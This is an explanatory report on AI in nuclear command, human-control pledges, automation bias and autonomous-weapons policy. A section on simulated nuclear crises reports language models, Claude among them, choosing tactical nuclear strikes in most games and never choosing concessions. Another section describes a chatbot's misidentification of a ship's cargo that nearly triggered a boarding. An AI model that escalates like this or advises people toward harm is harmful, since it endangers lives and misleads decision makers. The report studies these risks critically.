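The deadlines in the table all apply only if the president wants to launch the Minuteman missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A president who is prepared to lose the missiles can wait until the warheads land, or longer, if enough other weapons survive and someone is alive to order their use.

Missile submarines are the main reason this is possible, because an enemy cannot easily find them at sea. Their weakness is communication. A submerged submarine receives orders by very-low-frequency radio, which aircraft with long trailing antennas can transmit if ground stations are destroyed. O'Brien suggests a backup that Britain already uses, a "letter of last resort" in which the prime minister tells each captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Such a letter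 keeps the decision human, although its writer must decide without knowing anything about the attack.

If the United States rode out an attack, Lowther and McGiffin write, many Americans would die, the country might lose its leaders, and its forces and communications would be damaged. Firing the Minuteman missiles before the enemy's warheads landed would not stop those warheads. It would keep the Minutemen from being destroyed, and perhaps destroy some missiles the enemy had held back.

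Other measures, such as hardened communications, would help more weapons and leaders survive. Lowther and McGiffin mention missiles that move by road or rail, though these would require radically changing a modernization plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. O'Brien prefers cheaper steps, such as mobile command posts and restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft.

A government can also lower the alert level of its missiles so that crews need hours or days to prepare a launch. Nobody could then fire them on a false alarm. The usual objection is that both sides would rush to ready their missiles in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. This objection is weaker if the submarines stay ready to launch. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

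Automating the early stages could also leave more time to decide. Hays thinks that AI, if it worked properly, could make warnings clearer and so allow longer discussions among more people. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, see the same possibility but warn that AI could also raise more false alarms. They add that a country afraid of losing its forces to an enemy's better technology might adopt launch on warning, which would cancel the benefit. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" design, in which the system slows down when data is odd or uncertain. This suits a country that can absorb an attack before responding, but one that must launch by minute 20 may not have time for the delay.

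### When the president has no time to say no

A president with the sole power to order a launch can still have little real choice. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) says the president would have less than ten minutes to decide under launch on warning. He expects STRATCOM to press the president to launch if its officers are convinced the attack is real. He worries that the president could properly authorize a launch in response to a mistaken warning.

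In those minutes a president would have to understand the warning, ask how reliable it was, choose among several strikes and read out a code. The question about reliability is the easiest step to skip, because answering it takes time and the advisers on the line already seem sure. AI could make it even easier to skip. Kimball foresees that a president with little time would receive a list of responses drawn up by algorithms and trust it because of automation bias. Shanahan (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that combining many sources into one picture could give leaders false confidence in what they see. Stanislav Petrov knew that his satellites were unreliable, but a president who hears that an attack is 94 percent certain, in an example from Nazir and Imtiaz, doesn't know how the software arrived at the number.

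Launch on warning also makes it risky to wait. A president who asks at minute 19 for two more minutes to check the data will lose the Minuteman missiles if the attack is real. The officers on the call know this and will probably say so. If the country can retaliate from its submarines the next day, the president can take the two minutes to check.

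## Government pledges to keep nuclear decisions human, 2022 to 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. Most of their statements date from 2022 or later. A government that keeps its word will not let a computer order a launch, which addresses part of the worry about a president deciding in a hurry. But many of the statements don't specify how much of the president's information may come from a computer.

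In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he suggested such a statement in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found it weird and asked, "Why would anyone do that?" He thinks a sentence to that effect got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, largely because those officials had bigger concerns.

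The table lists the main texts, most of them from the Arms Control Association's collection, and shows which stages of a decision each one covers.

| Date | Who | Central words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons in general |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Assessing, deciding, executing |
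| October 2022 | United States (Nuclear Posture Review) | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Assessing, deciding, executing |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress (section 1638 of the defense act) | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing |
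| November 2025 | China (white paper) | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general, with no mention of nuclear ones |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Deciding, and perhaps more than use |
| May 2026 | United States (report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference) | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Assessing, deciding, executing |
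| 2026 | Russia (report to the same conference) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |

In September 2024, 63 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in South Korea. It repeats the 2022 American, British and French wording almost exactly. Pakistan endorsed it, but China and India did not.

The Arms Control Association last reviewed its list in July 2026, and later writing describes calls for action rather than new pledges. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to open talks on the subject at their September summit in Washington. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that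 the principle of human control had to be turned into operational safeguards.

### What the words cover

A government that promises human control over actions "informing" a decision has to keep people involved in reading the sensors and judging whether an attack is real, which was Stanislav Petrov's job. The Biden–Xi statement omits "informing", so under it software could detect an attack, assess it and recommend a reply, as long as a person made the final choice. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the statement was much simpler and less expansive than the American text. He would not call it an agreement and said only that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting.

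In section 1638, Congress says that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. This principle concerns carrying out an order, so a launch crew turning its keys would satisfy it, even though the crew does not know why the order was given. The section is a statement of policy, not a prohibition, though senators have since drafted a ban on AI launch decisions.

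The 2026 American text keeps "informing" but drops "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 review requires a person at every critical action, while the 2026 text might require only one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation. The change may mean nothing, but outsiders have little to go on besides the wording.

China's wording has changed more clearly. Saalman's (2026) study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that the November 2025 white paper returned to the broader wording China used at the United Nations in 2021, which refers to "relevant" weapon systems. This wording may cover more weapons than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, but it does not mention nuclear weapons, and China can decide which systems are relevant. The quoted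 passage does not cancel the 2024 statement.

India's sentence, which Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri delivered in Geneva, refers to decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons, which could include moving them or raising their alert level. Even one sentence was a step forward, because Saalman's study, published the same month, had found Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all.

Russia described its existing practice instead of making a promise. Its report also mentions strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. That oversight is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, whose crew would act only after losing contact with those leaders. A crew in a bunker would still count as human involvement, though.

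The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 shows how these texts differ. A government could claim that such a system met the Biden–Xi standard, because the president would have approved the responses, even if months in advance. It would struggle to claim that the system met the standard in the 2022 texts, because the computer alone would have judged that an attack was under way.

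It is also unclear whether the pledges apply after the first nuclear weapon explodes. The Nuclear Posture Review covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, but does not explicitly cover those made in between. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision. After that, he expects commanders to delegate, and thinks AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about firing nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region would strike their targets without separate approval. He says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but that people might see benefits in it in 30 years.

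None of the governments defined human control in these texts. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" refers to specific targets, so it suits a gun or a missile battery but not the judgment of whether a radar signal is real, which involves no target selection. Governments also disagree on terms. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Russia objected in December 2024 to putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not define it. Saalman points out that an aircraft or missile that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads could fall under two standards, because the United States promises human control for nuclear decisions but only "human judgment" for conventional force.

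The pledges do not provide for checking compliance either. Saltini and Pan write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that there is no simple way to verify such commitments. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states are not even discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### A free decision based on false information

A president can have full control of the decision and still start a war because of a computer's mistake. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) argues that people making decisions with the help of AI is a more immediate danger than software taking over the weapons.

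AI may soon have a larger part in missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by looking at an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Such software might have helped in June 1980, when a failed chip caused American screens to show missiles that did not exist. But Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon for now. The military has moved faster in using AI for ordinary intelligence analysis,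 where the danger is already real.

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military circulated an intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship. Four people described the episode to CNN, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation.

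Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders are used to trusting reports in that format.

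The story depends on anonymous sources. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon did not comment to CNN, and Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

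If the account is right, even the broader pledges would not have prevented the mistake. A human analyst asked the question, accepted the answer and circulated the report, so humans were involved in the actions that informed the decision. The officers who planned the boarding were also human and could have refused. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which fits the analyst but fits the officers less well. They trusted a familiar document and seem to have learned only at the end that a machine had helped write it. Teaching officers to be skeptical of AI would not help much if they can't tell which reports it helped write.

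Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

Officials caught the error because the operation took long enough for someone to recheck the underlying intelligence. A president facing a reported missile attack would have only minutes and might never see the original data.

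### How readily people take a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft.

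In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. They switched most often for a human adviser they believed was well tested, but when they believed the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI switched most often in the rounds with AI advice, at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent of the time for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects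 this.

The switching rate is an imperfect measure of bias because it includes people who followed good advice as well as bad. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear view, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing should probably listen to an adviser. But the 23 percent rate understates how often people yielded when the advice contradicted them. Random advice would contradict about half of all first answers, so participants may have switched in nearly half of those cases.

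*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a follow-up study that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found the military group better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and adds that some risks come from senior leaders' decisions about how to organize the work, not from individual operators. The result is encouraging for warning crews but less so for presidents, who have the final say and may have had no military training.

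### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

A leader could also receive bad advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment with language models that Nazir and Imtiaz described. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the other side could not tell that this had happened.

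Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of them, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions both times. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but they picked none of them in roughly 650 choices.

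Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

These games cannot show what a language model would do with real weapons or whether it would do worse than a person. There were no human players, nobody could die, and the games had winners and losers, which may have led the models to treat a concession as a loss. However, Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Researchers are widening the tests, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation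 and arms control as well as escalation.

The simulations are more useful as a warning about advice. A model that never considers concessions might leave them off the list of options it prepares for a president, who would then choose freely but without seeing the safest options. The Biden–Xi statement would allow this. Testing such a model without a deadline might not be enough if a deadline changes its behavior as much as it changed GPT-5.2's.

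### Building on a narrow promise

Supporters can accept all of this and still defend the pledges. A narrow promise is easier to agree on because it does not require anyone to reveal how a warning system works or to give up useful software. McGuire considers a demand to keep AI out of nuclear command and control entirely "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve warning and detection. He also notes that China is rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy. Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to get the 2024 sentence. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step but say much work remains.

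Kimball proposes that the nuclear states turn the principle into a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Under the proposal, their militaries would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check that the militaries follow good practice.

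More governments have adopted the principle, but none has made it much more specific. India, Pakistan and Russia have issued statements since late 2024, which would have been less likely if the first pledges had been detailed. In the same period, China returned to vaguer language and the United States shortened its text. The pledges may still lead to something stronger, but two years after the Biden–Xi statement, the United States and China had not built on it.

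### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan think a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because a system with a human in the loop can still be likely to fail. They propose that governments agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10,000,000 per year, and design their systems to stay below it. They borrow the method from nuclear power regulation. American regulators set a similar target in 1986 for large releases of radioactive material.

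Engineers would list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI software reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years. Other systems miss the error one time in 1,000, operators then miss it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch one time in ten. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000,000. This one type of error would use up the whole risk allowance, so the government would have to remove the software or add safeguards.

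The calculated risk also depends on automation bias. If operators come to trust the software and miss half of its errors instead of one in 100, the risk rises to one in 200,000 per year, even if a government keeps its pledge to leave those operators in place.

Reliable numbers are hard to find. False alarms serious enough to study are rare, and nobody has data on how often a president would order a launch in response to one. The total also leaves out any event that engineers fail to list, such as the radar echoes from the moon that the designers of the American warning system had not anticipated in 1960. Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques are weak at measuring human and organizational failings. They also accept that governments might be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or might find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still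 be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

Saltini and Pan want the ceiling to apply whether or not humans are in the loop, so under a ceiling alone, a government could remove the human if its engineers calculated that the machine made fewer mistakes. Anyone who thinks a person should decide regardless of the error rate would need both a ceiling and a pledge. Combining them seems sensible, since a ceiling would address the quality of the information and a pledge would keep the final choice with a person.

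### The four questions

A government could connect AI to a launch system today, and the Soviet Union probably could have connected a simpler trigger in the 1980s. No one knows how reliably the AI would recognize an attack.

Few people were asking for automated nuclear launch when the pledges began. Lowther and McGiffin had made their proposal from outside the chain of command, and the Pentagon officials who heard McGuire's suggestion could not see why anyone would want such a system. The governments were therefore giving up something they had little wish to build, so their pledges are weaker evidence of restraint than the Soviet General Staff's apparent rejection of a finished design.

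The governments that declined gave few reasons. Vaddi says the American sentence appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation, which suggests its drafters were thinking of accidents. In its 2024 statement, Russia treats the human decision maker as responsible for the use of force.

Officially, people still make nuclear decisions in all seven countries. None of the pledges has been tested in a real nuclear crisis. The closest thing to a test is the conventional operation against the Chinese ship, where officers had the power to stop the operation but used it only after someone went back and checked what the chatbot had written.

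## Human judgment rules for autonomous weapons

The United States promises less human control over conventional weapons than over nuclear ones. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012), and a January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment.

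### What the directive asks of people

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by the operator. The Patriot missile system in automatic mode is therefore autonomous, even when a crew is watching the screen.

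A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets, rank them, time the shot and guide itself to impact, as long as a person chooses the target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a drone that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. The primer also separates judgment from control. Judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a commander studies an area of desert, concludes that only enemy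 vehicles are there, and releases a drone to hunt them for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves each attack.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service says that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, one official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch the weapon on.

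The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see what the system is doing, and the display should show which actions are theirs and which the machine will take. In 2003, an officer who lacked this clarity ordered his launchers made "ready", which led to the destruction of an American F-18. Developers must also reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve the lowest risk by never firing.

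### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A major change in the software, targets or operating environment requires another review. The directive names no weapons, so the examples in this table are only illustrations.

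| Kind of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | No |
| Supervised defense of bases or crewed vehicles and ships, against equipment | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against equipment | A gun on a robot boat that shoots down drones | No, under the 2023 text |
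| Non-lethal and non-kinetic, against equipment | A jammer | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches for tanks by itself | Yes, twice |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles worried some specialists. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made a lethal robot dog easier to develop. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. The directive does not cover land mines or cyber weapons.

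It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), no weapon had needed the review as of March 2019, and in 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss particular systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed an offensive autonomous weapon, or perhaps developers kept their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid the paperwork. In the second case, the rule would have influenced what developers built without leaving a record.

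On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to complete it and required annual reviews afterwards. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The order asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not mention human judgment. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline. His letter to the Pentagon (Gallego, 2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such accidents in hastily fielded systems.

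By early December no new version was publicly known, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The congressional defense committees may hear of a change first, because the Pentagon must by law notify them within 30 days.

### Ships that had no time to ask

The exemption for supervised defense addresses a problem that navies had faced for decades. Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 meters above the water and an anti-ship missile flies 5 meters above it. Because of the Earth's curve, the radar cannot detect the missile until it is about 28 kilometers away. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 meters per second, arrives 93 seconds later, and one three times as fast arrives in 31 seconds. Phalanx, the last defense, works only over the final kilometer or two, which the slower missile crosses in three to seven seconds. Nobody can examine and approve each target in that time, especially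 when several missiles arrive together.

Navies therefore moved the human decision earlier. The crew decides whether the situation is dangerous enough to switch on the automatic mode, then monitors it and can switch it off. Crews using Aegis, the combat system that controls longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, can similarly order each launch themselves or let the system fire at anything that meets criteria they set beforehand.

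Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show the risks of failing to fire and of firing by mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Its captain had authorized the shot, so having a human make the decision did not prevent the mistake. The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

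Defensive automation at sea is easier to accept because its task is narrow. The weapon is meant to hit missiles, it stays with the ship it protects, and the crew can usually keep it switched off when friendly aircraft are near. Patriot lacks some of these advantages because it operates on land, often in crowded airspace.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew approved firing on a British Tornado that the software had mistaken for a radar-seeking missile, and both airmen died. On April 2, another Patriot unit, in automatic mode, shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

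A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had about one minute to decide. The software's criteria for identifying a radar-seeking missile were too broad. The crew had trained to recognize generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew less about other aircraft nearby. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had enough time to question the classification, but little training or outside information to help them do so.

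In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 war, which involved few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Telling crews to use semi-automatic mode would not have been enough, since a Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado in that mode.

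The exemption for supervised defense depends partly on a weapon's intended target, but these cases show that a system built to shoot at missiles can kill people if it mistakes their aircraft for a missile.

### Approvals at speed in the war with Iran

On the first day of the American war with Iran in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to data that was probably out of date, and NOTUS reports that the school was listed as a military facility. The strike was one of about 1,000 that day. The military coordinated them through Maven, a command system from the software company Palantir, reportedly with help from Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

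A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but approving the strike on the school could have taken longer. If 30 teams had shared the work, each would have had about 43 minutes per target. Planners could also have approved many targets before the war began. Neither account gives the number of reviewers or the time they took. Maven's role in the mistake is also unsettled.

Speed probably also makes it harder to catch errors in the target data. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a reviewer won't find the error by rereading the entry. That takes new information, such as a recent photograph, which someone has to gather for every target. A commander who wants a thousand strikes in a day has a strong reason to skip that work. Palantir has since changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could help, but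 reviewing old intelligence does not update it.

Gaza provides more direct evidence of hurried approval. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion catches none of the system's errors and only provides someone to hold responsible.

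Directive 3000.09 has little bearing on the strikes in Iran. It explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and that exclusion arguably covers software that recommends targets. If people chose the targets, the bombs and missiles were at most semi-autonomous and needed no senior review under the directive. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules.

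### Anthropic's contract limits

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over whether a supplier could limit how the military used its AI. The Pentagon had announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic later asked how the military was using Claude, and officials feared that the company might try to restrict them. The officials asked AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

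Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense, but said current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued. A district court blocked the measures on March 26, but an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay on April 8. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the district court's ruling.

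Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since nobody outside the government knows of Claude or any similar model operating in an autonomous weapon, and the directive's review still applied. The Pentagon was also reasonably concerned that a company could withdraw a tool troops depended on. But the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, whereas it could not change the contract without Anthropic's consent. Trump's June memorandum went further and required that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military relies on.

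### What Congress wrote, and a new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the human judgment rule into law in its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill repeats the directive's phrase and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would keep a central collection of failures and near misses.

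These records could help investigators see what an approval was based on. The supervision requirement is harder to apply. One reason to want autonomous weapons is that they can work where the enemy jams radio links, but nobody can supervise a drone they cannot contact. A strict reading of the draft would rule out that use. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and NOTUS points out that it never explains what human judgment would consist of. The office that would oversee much of the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

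The draft is firmer on nuclear weapons and would categorically ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the pledges and the policy statement that Congress passed earlier, this would be a legal prohibition. It would prevent an American dead hand of the kind Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but software could still assess an attack. The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

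The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither seems to have become law. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress on October 22 to include strong safeguards.

The Pentagon is building an organization to use autonomous weapons in large numbers. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and want the command to begin operating by October 1. Creating the command requires legislation, but Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress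 does not act, according to the memo, which is dated November 30.

The directive would bind the new commander, since combatant commanders need approval to use autonomous weapons that fall outside the exemptions. But the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. An operator who has to watch more drones can give each one less attention, so pressure to let the drones choose their own targets will probably grow.

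### No treaty from the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. A formal group of experts took over in 2017 and works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. About 30 countries want a ban, but the United States does not support one and argues that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians.

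The UN had set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty, but the year is almost over and there is still no treaty. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that governments had made modest progress on a draft text but had not met the main goals, partly because they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### Is a flexible standard good enough?

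A fixed rule would have trouble covering both a ship under missile attack and soldiers in a city. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, would be nearly useless if a person had to approve every shot, but letting every weapon fire under supervision alone would allow infantry to send armed robots into streets full of civilians. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds expects any policy on AI to be out of date within six months.

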